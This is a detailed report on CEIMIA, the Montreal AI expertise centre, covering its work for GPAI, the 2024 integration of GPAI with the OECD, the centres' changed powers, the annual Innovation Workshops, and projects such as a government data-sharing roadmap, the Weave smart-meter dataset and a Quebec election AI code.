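# CEIMIA after the 2024 merger of the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's AI work

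## What CEIMIA did for GPAI before 2024, and why GPAI was reorganised

CEIMIA, the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal on Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit organisation that the governments of Canada and Quebec created in 2020. Its job was to support expert working groups of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an association of governments. In July 2024 GPAI's members agreed to merge those groups into a larger structure run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). CEIMIA kept a seat in that structure but no longer had working groups of its own to support.

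### GPAI and the OECD

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that analyses public policy and negotiates common standards among its member countries. In 2019 those countries adopted the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which includes principles such as transparency, safety and accountability. OECD staff then set up the AI Policy Observatory, an online platform of data on AI trends and policies, and ONE AI, a network of outside specialists.

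Canada and France began planning GPAI in June 2018 as an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess climate research for governments. The United States stayed out at first. According to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), an essay from the Washington research institute Brookings, it joined in 2020 partly to influence the new body, and the name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The United States also favoured putting the secretariat at the OECD and basing the new body on the OECD's principles. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020.

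In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the fifteen founding members gave GPAI four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They wanted it to produce research and practical projects. Policy stayed with the OECD, and GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) confined GPAI to applying AI and implementing the agreed principles rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy". In *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, a blog post from the 2020 kick-off, OECD staff predicted that GPAI's pilots and experiments would strengthen the basis of the OECD's own policy analysis. GPAI and the OECD remained separate bodies, and every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer saying so.

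Under the terms of reference, GPAI's expert working groups proposed projects each year to a Steering Committee of six government representatives and six experts, which assembled them into a work plan. The plan then went to the Executive Council, where every member government had a representative and a two-thirds majority could settle disputed decisions. Once the council had approved the plan, the experts carried out the projects. Governments could comment on drafts, but the experts who led the project approved the finished report, and the experts alone were responsible for its contents. Ministers met once a year to decide on themes, admit new members and discuss results.

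Two sets of staff supported this work. The secretariat, hosted by the OECD, prepared the governments' meetings and papers. Its mandate excluded the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The Expert Support Centres in Montreal and Paris planned the experts' meetings, ran the election of their chair, helped with projects, took in outside contributions and hired contractors. GPAI's members funded the secretariat in equal shares, but the centres needed other funding, chiefly from their own governments. The experts served as individuals for three-year terms, and GPAI did not pay them. A centre's staff or contractors therefore had to do much of the paid work on GPAI's reports.

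### The Montreal centre

The federal innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and Quebec's minister of international relations, Nadine Girault, first announced the Montreal centre on 6 September 2019, in Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). They announced its opening on the day GPAI launched, with pledges of up to C$15 million over five years for the centre and GPAI together. Montréal International, an agency that works to bring international organisations to the city, was to set up the centre, according to the English text of that announcement in Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*. An accompanying agreement between the two governments allowed Quebec to present its own scientific perspectives within Canada's delegation and to recommend experts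 for the working groups.

The centre began work on 9 July 2020. Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020) names Jacques Rajotte, a lawyer and senior executive, as interim director, and lists a small board that met for the first time four days later. The board included an official from each government, a vice-president of Montréal International, the head of OBVIA (a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI), and Marc-Étienne Ouimette of the company Element AI, who was chairing the board by 2024. English documents of the period call the centre ICEMAI, but it later used its French acronym, CEIMIA, in both languages.

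CEIMIA took on two of GPAI's four working groups, Responsible AI and Data Governance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, was to co-chair the Responsible AI group. The Paris centre, at the French digital research institute Inria, took on the other two, which covered the future of work and innovation and commercialisation. In December 2023 member governments added a third centre for work on generative AI, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo.

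### What "support" meant in practice

The founding members had promised "administrative and research support" from the centres, a broad phrase. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* for the year to March 2024 describes its work in more detail, though all the figures are the centre's own. By then GPAI had 29 members and about 150 experts. CEIMIA described its staff as specialists in structuring, financing and managing applied AI projects, and most of the work it reported was of that kind.

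In many projects, CEIMIA first put in seed money, more than C$3.5 million in total since it began, and then looked for partners to add to it. The largest sums came from two governments. The United Kingdom provided C$3.3 million for work on data justice (fairness in the collection and use of data about people) and data trusts (which manage data on others' behalf). It also gave C$2.1 million over three years for a database to support carbon neutrality. Singapore provided C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow sensitive data to be used without exposing it. CEIMIA counted 28 projects and 50 deliverables, 34 of which it classed as applied. These totals include projects that CEIMIA ran independently of GPAI, so they overstate its work for GPAI.

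The products of 2023–24 included an introductory technical demonstration of a privacy-enhancing technology, a framework for comparing AI regulation, tools for assessing data justice and a way of validating public health systems before deployment. Some of this work was research and some was closer to software testing. Each product required somebody to find partners, draw up contracts and keep a group of unpaid experts in several countries on schedule.

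CEIMIA also played a large part in GPAI's annual summits. Montreal hosted the 2020 summit online, and Paris, Tokyo and New Delhi hosted the next three. CEIMIA organised nine of the content sessions in Tokyo and seven in New Delhi. At these sessions, experts presented their projects to the governments that had approved them.

In September 2023 CEIMIA and Inria held the first GPAI Innovation Workshop, a two-day meeting in Montreal. Nearly 110 people attended, including 19 GPAI experts and 59 government delegates from 18 countries. Governments and experts drew up project plans together on generative AI and on AI and the environment. Under the ordinary procedure, governments mostly reacted to proposals that experts had already written. At the New Delhi summit later that year, GPAI ministers commended the support centres, among others, for bringing members and experts closer together, and cited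 the workshop as an example.

### The end of the hosting agreement

The same ministers had a more pressing problem. The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum of understanding among Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. According to a concept note that the secretariat prepared at members' request (GPAI, 2024), members negotiated over a new memorandum during 2023 but failed to agree, and they backed a six-month extension of the hosting arrangement, to 30 June 2024, to gain time. The note does not include a reason for the failure to agree.

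At the 2023 summit they also accepted a proposal from GPAI's chair, India, for a small working group on the partnership's future. Eighteen members joined it at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its existing governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The council chose the joint body that day and asked the working group for a detailed plan that kept GPAI's identity and brand and included the experts and the support centres.

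The centres' role was hard to settle. The Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June on condition that the text clarify that role. The secretariat circulated a revised version three days later, and one member then asked for further changes on the equal standing of all members and on oversight of the budget. The council approved the final text on 26 June and sent it to ministers, treating silence as consent. The deadline for ministers to respond was 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement was due to end.

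The expired contract explains the timing of the reorganisation better than the choice to reorganise, since members could have kept GPAI as it was and housed the secretariat elsewhere. In the concept note, the secretariat argued that a joint body would be cheaper and more efficient. It would need one secretariat instead of two with overlapping work, and members outside the OECD would pay an initial €20,000 a year instead of the €54,000 that GPAI members had been paying. The secretariat had an interest in the outcome, because the OECD hosted it and one of the two options would have moved it out.

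The Brookings essay goes further back, to GPAI's design. Its first complaint is that Canada and France had wanted an institution under their own leadership, and that they in effect organised all the substantive work because CEIMIA in Montreal and its counterpart in Paris oversaw the working groups. Other members felt little ownership of the results. The centres did not formally have this power. The 2022 terms of reference describe their role as "operational and administrative assistance", leave the approval of projects to the Executive Council, and let any single member block a significant outside collaboration that a centre had arranged. But those terms date from two years after the launch, and staff who find the money and manage the contractors can shape a project a great deal without a vote, so the essay's account of how members felt is plausible.

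The essay's second complaint, about money, needs more qualification. GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and according to the essay the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. The separate centres made matters worse, it argues, because governments find it "nearly impossible" to give money to another government. However, CEIMIA is a non-profit, and by its own account it had raised C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom and C$1.5 million from Singapore. Foreign governments could pay for particular projects in Montreal, but this could not provide a steady income for GPAI as a whole.

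The essay treats confusion over GPAI's mission as its most serious problem. Many experts believed they had joined to make policy recommendations, but several governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy belonged to officials with a formal mandate and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts had some grounds for their belief, since an early French government outline of the original panel had participating countries commit to "consider and advance" its conclusions. By 2022 the terms of reference supported the governments' position, but according to the essay, the misunderstanding had already frustrated experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs, while the OECD's own network was producing definitions and classification schemes that governments could use. CEIMIA's count of 50 deliverables does little to rebut this criticism, since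 a finished deliverable may go unused. The essay warmly welcomes the merger, however, so its comparison of the two bodies may favour the OECD.

### The New Delhi announcement

Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, chaired a meeting of GPAI ministers in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. The ministers reached consensus on the partnership's future, according to an Indian government release, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (Press Information Bureau, 2024). In the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024), they announced an "integrated partnership" of all OECD and GPAI members on an equal footing, under the GPAI brand. They also recalled their commitment at the previous summit to GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

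The new body began with 44 countries on six continents, according to the OECD (2024). Six of them were GPAI members from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. It has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, which now calls the support centres "Centres of the GPAI Expert Community".

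The important clause of the declaration for CEIMIA was the ministers' decision to combine GPAI's expert group with ONE AI, the OECD's expert network. GPAI's four working groups and ONE AI's six would form one community, which the concept note placed under the coordination of the OECD secretariat. Ministers promised the centres an "active role" in this community but left their specific rights and limits to the concept note. CEIMIA's managers had expected the change. In the activity report, they planned for the following year to build on the centre's strengths in running projects and mobilising partners, develop its own portfolio, and find more sources of money.

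## How the 2024 agreement changed the centres' powers and projects

The rules for the centres are in the concept note that ministers attached to the New Delhi Declaration. The note remains the governing text, and the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* refers readers to it for full details. The secretariat wrote it as a proposal, mostly in the conditional, and left several procedures for members to work out later.

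### What the centres gained and lost

Under GPAI's note, governments run the integrated partnership through three bodies. Ministers meet in the Council, which gives general direction. The Plenary, which includes every member government, meets at least twice a year to adopt the programme of work (the official list of activities) and the budget, and to approve publications. Between those meetings, a smaller Steering Group, which might meet monthly, prepares proposals for the Plenary but cannot make decisions.

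CEIMIA, Inria and NICT each received a seat on the Steering Group, where they may propose agenda items, including projects. In the Plenary they are observers, like the representatives of business, trade unions and civil society, so they can take part in discussions but not in decisions. They also attend the Council. Under the note, they may propose practical projects, run innovation workshops and lead a Lab, an Incubator and an Academy, all of which were only proposals in 2024.

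The centres cannot vote in the Plenary or block its decisions. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government can block a centre's proposal. The Plenary must also approve any output that carries the GPAI brand. The partnership's budget does not pay for projects outside the programme of work, so the centres rely on their own governments and any outside support they can find to fund them.

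The centres' formal standing improved under the 2024 agreement. They still have no vote, but they had none in the old GPAI either, and no seats on its Steering Committee. They lost influence indirectly, through a change in who writes official reports. The old secretariat had to leave the substance of reports to the experts and the centres' staff who helped them. The Secretariat now drafts official reports and can invite experts itself, so how much a centre contributes to them depends largely on how far the Secretariat involves it.

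### The official and associated routes

An official report begins with an activity in the programme of work. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comment. It then writes the full text, consulting the experts again, and submits it to the Plenary, which can ask for changes or approve the report and declassify it (clear it for publication). The report appears with the GPAI and OECD logos on a web page that the Secretariat administers. The Secretariat also plans all events under the GPAI brand and designs the partnership's databases.

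A centre can still contribute to official work. The Tokyo centre is working with the Secretariat to study agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. At the June 2026 Plenary, the centre's head, Yuko Harayama, presented case studies based on interviews with companies and other organisations, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). Under a separate agenda item, she and the directors of the other two centres presented the results of their associated projects.

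The rules for associated projects, set out in an annex to the concept note, are much shorter. Experts, with or without a centre's support, may propose work "outside of or in complement to" the programme of work. They inform members through the Secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and its use of the affiliated brand. The results appear under that brand, whose logo and colours should show a link with GPAI but distinguish the work from anything the Plenary has approved. The centres now use the label "GPAI Associated Project". Governments can also submit project ideas, supply use cases and test the resulting tools, according to the OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community’s Innovation Workshop*.

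The associated route should be faster than the official one. An official report goes to the Plenary at least twice, members receive meeting papers three weeks in advance, and every government has to accept the result. The Plenary can decide in writing between meetings, but if both stages wait for a meeting, about six months could pass between the outline and approval. An associated project has a single three-week comment period at the start. The annex does not require governments to review the finished work, so the experts keep much of the control over content that they had before the merger.

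Some of the centres' partners value this freedom. IIA-LNCC, the AI institute of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, was the local organiser of the 2026 workshop. Its *About the Workshop* contrasts the OECD's "greater political bureaucracy" with independent initiatives that preserve agility and intellectual freedom. This is the host's opinion, and it gives no examples of official work that the OECD delayed or changed.

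Official work has more authority because every member government has agreed to its publication, whereas an associated report commits no government to anything. The OECD presents this as a division of labour, with consensus on policy under the GPAI brand and exploratory, applied work under the associated one. The arrangement suits a software tool or a training course, which people can adopt without their government's endorsement. It works less well for recommendations that governments are supposed to follow. Under the note, the Plenary may still take up a project or output from the expert community and, if it approves the work, publish it with both logos.

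The OECD's AI budget and fees from non-OECD members pay for the Secretariat's work on official outputs. Whoever runs an associated project must fund it from other sources. The note contains no commitment to pay the centres for contributing to official outputs.

The biggest gap in the rules is that members have three weeks to comment on a project, but the note does not state what happens if one of them opposes it. The note could mean that the centre only has to hear the objection and may then go ahead. It could also mean that a single objection is enough to withhold the affiliated brand, because the partnership works by consensus and the brand uses its name. The old rules clearly allowed a single member to veto outside collaborations. Under either reading of the new rules, a centre would probably try to satisfy an objecting government, because it needs governments to test its tools and attend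 its workshops.

The note is also inconsistent about the Plenary's role in associated work. Its main text says the centres propose practical projects "for the consideration of the Plenary", following the process in the annex, but the annex requires only that members be told and given time to comment. Later practice has made it less clear whether associated projects are separate from the partnership's annual plan. The 2025 plan listed that year's workshop in Tokyo as an associated project, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine associated projects "under the 2026 Work Plan", whereas CEIMIA refers to a separate associated work plan. Including an associated project in the annual plan makes it more visible to governments, but the annex still bars paying for it from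 the partnership's budget.

### The Network of Centres

The centres began to organise themselves before governments had settled these rules. They held their second Innovation Workshop in Paris in May 2024, less than two weeks before the Executive Council asked for a clearer account of their role. The workshop led CEIMIA, Inria and NICT to sign a three-way memorandum of understanding, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités* (2025). The Tokyo centre formally opened on 1 July. In October the three centres met for three days at Inria's office to discuss their joint role in the new partnership, according to NICT's *Participation in the OECD Global Strategic Group* (2024). They also discussed the 2025 work plan and the next workshop with the Secretariat.

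The three centres work together through the Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI. CEIMIA describes the centres as independent and separately funded, so the network coordinates them without replacing them. It also plans projects that span the subjects the old GPAI had divided among the centres. A project for students, for example, combines an activity from each centre.

CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* sets out a cycle of four activities, which include the three initiatives named in the concept note. At an Innovation Workshop, experts and governments draft ideas for projects. The Lab is for exploratory research and experiments. In the Incubator, the centres develop and test promising work with governments or organisations that sponsor it. The Academy turns the results into courses and teaching materials. Associated projects can't draw on the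 partnership's own budget, so a good idea from a workshop can still stall at the incubator stage if no sponsor pays for it.

CEIMIA reports that it has focused more on associated projects since the merger, many of which extend work from its two former groups. It still has to keep governments interested, and the Plenary is one place to do so. According to CEIMIA (2026), the three centres presented their results and upcoming projects to members at the November 2025 meeting and continued work on the 2027 plan.

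The centres have a new official name but appear to hold the same seats as in 2024. The OECD lists them as participants in the Council and the Steering Group. Its short list of Plenary observers does not mention them, but all three directors presented work to the Plenary in June 2026, so the list is probably just a summary. The concept note invites members to review their working methods regularly, so they could clarify the rules on objections without negotiating a new agreement.

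### Four Innovation Workshops

The Innovation Workshop is the centres' main opportunity to plan projects directly with governments. Participants work in small groups on themes agreed beforehand. The first workshop, in Montreal in 2023, had a parallel session on Africa with ten experts from seven institutions, according to CEIMIA. Since then the event has moved to a new country each year.

CEIMIA reports that participants in Paris spent 12 hours in working sessions and produced ten project ideas with plans for carrying them out. Of the 24 countries represented, 14 were GPAI members. Chile attended for the first time, as a guest from outside GPAI. Inria Chile's *Chile participates in global Artificial Intelligence meeting* (2024) adds that the organisers wanted a recurring channel between governments and experts, and saw the event as preparation for the AI summit in Paris the following February.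 CEIMIA and Inria presented the results to members in New Delhi in July 2024.

The Tokyo workshop was the largest, with more than 170 participants by the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's count, 44% of them from government agencies. Of all participants, 41% came from Asia and 12% from Africa. The workshop was an associated event, but the OECD supported it, and a senior OECD official presented the conclusions with the three directors.

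CEIMIA was the lead organiser of the 2026 GPAI Innovation Workshop in Rio de Janeiro, held at the invitation of Brazil's science ministry. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) gives an attendance of 75, little more than half the number who attended in person in Tokyo. IIA-LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026) gives about 60, and separately mentions 27 Brazilian researchers and experts. The two organisers may have counted different groups. IIA-LNCC had also advertised the event beforehand as being for around 60 experts, so its later figure may repeat the plan.

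| Workshop | Attendance | Themes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 2023 | Nearly 110, including 19 GPAI experts and 59 government delegates; 18 governments | Generative AI; AI and the environment | Project ideas with outline work plans |
| Paris, 22–23 May 2024 | About 120, including 30 GPAI experts and 59 government representatives; 24 countries | AI safety; wider access to AI; environment and sustainable agriculture | Ten project ideas; the memorandum between the centres |
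| Tokyo, 28–29 May 2025 | Over 170 from 41 countries, 137 of them in person | AI in the Global South; compatible governance frameworks; multilingual and multicultural AI; open-source AI | Five proposals; two new associated projects in 2026 |
| Rio de Janeiro, 19–20 May 2026 | 75 from over 15 countries by CEIMIA's count; about 60 people by IIA-LNCC's | AI literacy; cooperation on governance; use of local knowledge; cultural diversity in AI training | Ideas for future associated projects |

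These events are meant to produce projects, so attendance is a poor measure of their success. The number of ideas produced, ten in Paris, is a better measure, but it doesn't show how many found a sponsor. Tokyo's results are easier to check because the organisers published the proposals and the OECD later published a list of new projects.

The Rio workshop also showed that the affiliated brand has not prevented confusion. IIA-LNCC, a co-organiser, called the workshop GPAI's "annual meeting" and described the three centres as GPAI's coordinators, but under the concept note the Plenary is the main working body and the OECD Secretariat coordinates. If a co-organiser can make these mistakes, outside readers may well mistake an associated report for one that governments have approved.

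### From the Tokyo workshop to the 2026 work plan

The organisers chose four themes for Tokyo after surveying experts and other stakeholders, and one was "Multilingual and multicultural AI". On the first day, participants worked in 12 groups spread across the themes. On the second day, the groups on each theme combined their ideas.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly on languages with abundant written data, so the models represent other languages and cultures poorly. To address this, the participants working on languages proposed a "Multicultural AI Consortium", according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center. The consortium would build datasets for neglected languages, using a United Nations list of endangered languages, and develop ways to measure whether AI systems are culturally safe. Its partners would include local communities, holders of traditional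 knowledge, governments and universities.

The proposal went to the GPAI Plenary in June 2025 with the other results, when it could still have become either official or associated work. The OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI*, a blog post about the workshop, listed pilot projects on multilingual datasets among several ideas for "upcoming GPAI and GPAI-associated initiatives". By the 2026 work plan, the proposal had become an associated project with a longer title, *Multilingual and multicultural AI: Empowering vernacular voices*.

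The project's scope had changed too. The OECD describes a plan to develop culturally aware datasets and AI models with communities, cultural experts, governments and researchers. The datasets were part of the Tokyo proposal, but the OECD does not mention the proposal's consortium, United Nations list or measures of cultural safety. The models are an ambitious addition, since training or adapting them takes computing power and specialist staff as well as data. The OECD gives no budget, timetable or lead centre, so it is hard to judge whether the centres can deliver the models.

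The project went from workshop to work plan in less than a year, which supports the centres' claim that the workshops lead to projects. This is weaker evidence about the three-week comment process, because neither the OECD's nor the Tokyo centre's account records any comments from members. The subject came up again at the Rio workshop in May 2026, where a session on cultural diversity and AI training gave the centres more advice in the project's first year.

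The other new project, *Living labs for impact*, came from the Tokyo groups on the Global South. They proposed "AI Living Labs" where people could demonstrate socially useful AI and share data, examples and methods. The 2026 version is a virtual, open-access platform for collecting, testing and sharing good practice. This is probably easier for three separately funded centres to run than physical laboratories. The proposals on governance frameworks and open-source tools did not become new associated projects that year, although the OECD had listed both subjects for further work.

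## What CEIMIA has worked on since the merger

CEIMIA's projects since mid-2024 fall into three groups: those begun by GPAI's old working groups, those continuing under the associated label, and those CEIMIA runs alone or with a few partners outside GPAI. The third group has become more prominent. CEIMIA's news page announced four such projects between November 2025 and November 2026, three of them for users in Canada. The only GPAI-associated activity in its headlines in that period was the Rio workshop. Headlines are a rough measure, because a mentoring scheme can run for a year without making news. Still, they fit poorly with CEIMIA's stated shift towards associated work.

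### CEIMIA's output and adoption figures

CEIMIA reports 87 project outputs between 2021 and March 2025, 35 of them in 2024–25. It also reports that more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its results since 2021.

The number for 2024–25 is probably high partly because the working groups were ending. At least three of their reports were due in November or December 2024, around GPAI's summit in Belgrade, and CEIMIA has no such backlog to publish in later years. The total also includes different kinds of work. That year's projects produced research reports and a legal analysis as well as tools, though Sophie Fallaha, CEIMIA's executive director, describes the 35 as practical tools.

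The adoption figure is more relevant, but it is vague. CEIMIA does not name the organisations or separate those that tried a tool in a workshop from those that use it routinely. Because the figure covers four years, it can't show whether adoption rose or fell after the merger. CEIMIA's partners provide some better evidence on individual projects.

### Work begun in GPAI's working groups

Governments hold health, farming and administrative data that AI developers could use, but officials are often unsure when they may share it and on what terms. GPAI's Data Governance group began a two-phase project on this problem. In the first phase, experts studied four cases of governments sharing data with the private sector, according to the OECD's *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*. The project examined Taiwan's Health Passbook, an existing scheme through which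 citizens can share their health data with approved app developers.

For the second phase, the support centres hired the consultancy Oxford Insights to turn these findings into a practical guide. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Rogerson, Rahim et al., 2024) sets out the resulting roadmap. A government team first checks that it has the right staff and authority. It also needs a data protection law and a capable regulator, which are prerequisites in the roadmap because a project team cannot supply them itself.

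The team then picks a use case, which consists of a problem, an AI application that might help and the data developers would need. Next it chooses a sharing mechanism, such as a contract with one company, open data for anyone or a data commons with many contributors and users. Finally, it decides who will oversee the arrangement. At each stage, the team answers questions on strategy, stakeholders, law, technology and ethics.

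According to CEIMIA's *The Role of Governments as a Provider of Data for AI*, governments should be able to answer yes on all these dimensions before they share data. The roadmap also has an optional template for comparing use cases, in which teams score each answer from zero to three and add up the scores. The two tests can conflict, because a popular use case could get the highest total despite a zero for its legal basis. A careful team would have to rule out such cases before scoring the rest.

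More than 20 government bodies applied to test a draft, and Oxford Insights worked with three of them:

- **Uruguay.** The digital government agency chose health data, for predicting disease and reading medical images. It narrowed the mechanism to three options and then paused, because it needed to consult the health ministry, which holds the data.
- **Jigawa State, Nigeria.** The state had little money for the work and no established data governance policies, so the consultants advised a small pilot. The team chose agriculture over health and education because its data collection was furthest along. It settled on a model in which one government unit coordinates, other units share in decisions and farmers' associations meet with officials regularly.
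- **Türkiye.** The president's Digital Transformation Office was already building a shared data space for public bodies and had picked its first use, predicting the risk of workplace accidents. It used the roadmap to clarify who was responsible for what and to find gaps in its privacy plans.

The pilots improved the roadmap. Türkiye had started from a mechanism and the other two from a sector, so Rogerson and colleagues rewrote it to allow for different starting points. The pilots are weaker evidence that the roadmap leads to data sharing, since all three ended with plans and further consultation. Rogerson and colleagues acknowledge that, for lack of time, they worked only with officials, not with outside data users or the public. Turkish officials suggested using the roadmap again in later phases of their project, which is encouraging, although the consultants who reported this also wrote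 the roadmap.

The working group approved the roadmap for release in November 2024. GPAI and OECD members did not approve it, because the experts had planned it before the merger. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* carries the same disclaimer for the group's other late reports. CEIMIA has continued the project under the associated label. GPAI (2025) issued a French translation of the roadmap, and the OECD lists workshops for member governments in 2026. CEIMIA is still inviting governments to test it.

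One new test of the roadmap is outside government. In July 2026 the Canadian technology company Animikii announced a pilot with CEIMIA and an Indigenous community, in Animikii News River's *AI moves fast. Human hearts move slow* (2026). CEIMIA has since announced a partnership with Animikii and the Sandy Bay Ojibway First Nation, presumably for the same pilot. The project combines the roadmap with Niiwin, Animikii's data platform, which it designed around Indigenous principles of data ownership and control. Animikii expects the roadmap to need changes, because community data raises questions that government data does not. Animikii's chief executive, Jeff Ward, also belongs to GPAI's expert group on responsible AI, according to Mila, so GPAI contacts may have helped bring about this bilateral project. The partners have not yet announced results.

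The other large project from the old groups was a report on gender equality and diversity in AI, which CEIMIA produced with Mila for the Responsible AI group. The project team consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries, made 14 recommendations and wrote a separate guide for governments on carrying them out. Mila and CEIMIA launched both documents on 26 November 2024 (Le Peuch, *In the Spotlight*, 2025). CEIMIA lists the project's impacts as the consultations, the documents and the launch event, which drew more than 100 people. It does not name any government that has acted on a recommendation.

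### Mentoring and the other associated projects

Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, which GPAI started in 2023, pairs teams building AI products with expert mentors. The mentors help them deal with problems such as bias and the handling of personal data before their products reach more users. For the second round, in 2024, CEIMIA added a West African strand with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian agency that funds research in developing countries.

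CEIMIA first had to prepare mentors in the region. Between April and June 2024, 40 African mentors took a ten-hour, four-module course on GPAI's tools, AI governance in Africa, ways to assess a system, and gender and inclusion. About 20 of them now lead the scheme with IDRC and the African Centre for Technology Studies, while CEIMIA gives technical support under a formal agreement. This handover of part of the work to local mentors and institutions is some of the better evidence in CEIMIA's 2024–25 report. CEIMIA also reports that the teams learned to reduce bias and manage data better, but it gives no before-and-after measurements of their products.

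The scheme opened applications for a third worldwide group of teams in 2025 and continues in 2026 as one of nine associated projects. The OECD describes only seven of the nine and does not name the other two. Besides the mentoring scheme, the data roadmap and the two new projects from the Tokyo workshop, it describes three:

- VIADUCT, which brings together data holders and AI developers to find lawful and worthwhile ways of sharing training data.
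- The AI@Work Labs Network, which links laboratories that study AI's effects on employment.
- A student project, to which CEIMIA contributes an activity called SimuvAction.

The OECD does not name a lead centre for most of these projects, so CEIMIA's share of the plan is uncertain. CEIMIA clearly has a large role in the mentoring scheme and the data roadmap, which it was already supporting before the merger. The plan therefore lets CEIMIA continue older work, but there is less sign of new projects that it devised itself.

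### Weave and the interoperability report

CEIMIA and the UK's Centre for AI and Climate built Weave, a free database of British household electricity use, with funding from the British government. Researchers could use such data with AI to forecast local demand and help grids run on less fossil fuel, but the companies that operate Britain's local networks published their smart-meter data separately and in hard-to-use formats. Weave's software collects data from four of these companies, converts it to a common format and puts it online.

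The data shows consumption every half hour. To protect privacy, the companies add up the readings of all the homes on a feeder, the low-voltage cable that serves a street or group of buildings. The database covers about 100,000 feeders and two million meters, according to *Weave Half Hourly Energy Consumption*, an entry on the data portal of SSEN, a British network operator. That is an average of 20 meters per feeder, which is detailed enough to study demand in a neighbourhood but not in a single home.

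CEIMIA calls Weave the largest open smart-meter dataset in the world and reports downloads from more than 40 countries. Participants used it in hackathons at Columbia University and the British prime minister's office. SSEN recommends the data on its portal, and Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy innovation centre, held a webinar on its practical uses in April 2025 (*Weave*, 2025). This is stronger evidence of use than exists for most of CEIMIA's reports, though a download does not show that anyone changed how a grid operates.

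Weave's upkeep may be a weakness. By spring 2026, one developer had made all 133 changes recorded in its public code repository, Centre for AI and Climate's *Weave* (2024), and only one of them in the previous year. The team describes the software as relatively stable, so it may need few changes. But the database could quickly fall out of date if a network company altered its files while that developer was unavailable.

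CEIMIA's report *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) has a much broader subject, and there is less evidence that it has been used. It addresses the growing number of AI laws and standards, which leaves companies unsure which ones to follow. It distinguishes technical interoperability, where different systems can connect and exchange data, from regulatory interoperability, where rules deliberately overlap, for example because several countries adopt the same standard.

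The authors looked for lessons in nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. They concluded that governments and industry should agree early on definitions and measurements, check compliance in ways that others can trust, bring engineers and regulators together, and leave room to adapt the rules. They then wrote separate plans for governments, companies and civil society, and a joint one for standards bodies and international organisations. The plan for governments starts with common standards and pilots, moves on to systems for verifying compliance, and ends with cross-border arrangements.

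That plan takes five years, with cross-border work beginning in the fourth. In *CEIMIA releases report focused on path forward for AI interoperability*, Le Peuch (2025) reports Fallaha's warning at the launch that the current phase of AI development might be the last chance to lay such foundations. If she is right, the cross-border work may come too late. Faveri and colleagues list the speed of technical change among the main obstacles.

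Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the report and its related events. CEIMIA describes itself as a "neutral broker" and the report as independent, and the authors disclosed the funding and declared no conflicts of interest. However, Google operates in many countries and so stands to gain from more consistent rules. The American standards body ANSI publicised the findings in *CEIMIA Releases Sector Specific Roadmaps for AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (2025), but this is weak evidence of wider uptake because one of ANSI's senior officers had sat on the project's advisory group.

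CEIMIA has done related work directly for the Canadian government. According to CEIMIA, the two organised an online G7 workshop in July 2025 on helping businesses apply the G7's voluntary AI principles. Participants discussed a risk-management toolkit for organisations adopting AI.

### The election code and other projects

After publishing work on AI and elections together, CEIMIA and IVADO, a research consortium led by the Université de Montréal, developed a code of conduct for political parties. Quebec's National Assembly expressed support for the code in 2026. Then, on 24 August, six weeks before the provincial election, four parties with seats in the assembly endorsed it: the Coalition avenir Québec, the Liberals, the Parti Québécois and Québec solidaire.

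According to IVADO (2026), the code's four principles are transparency, responsible use, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. Parties that sign it promise, among other things, not to use AI to make or spread content likely to mislead voters. IVADO and CEIMIA offer training for party staff, along with practical aids such as a Université Laval guide to labelling AI content.

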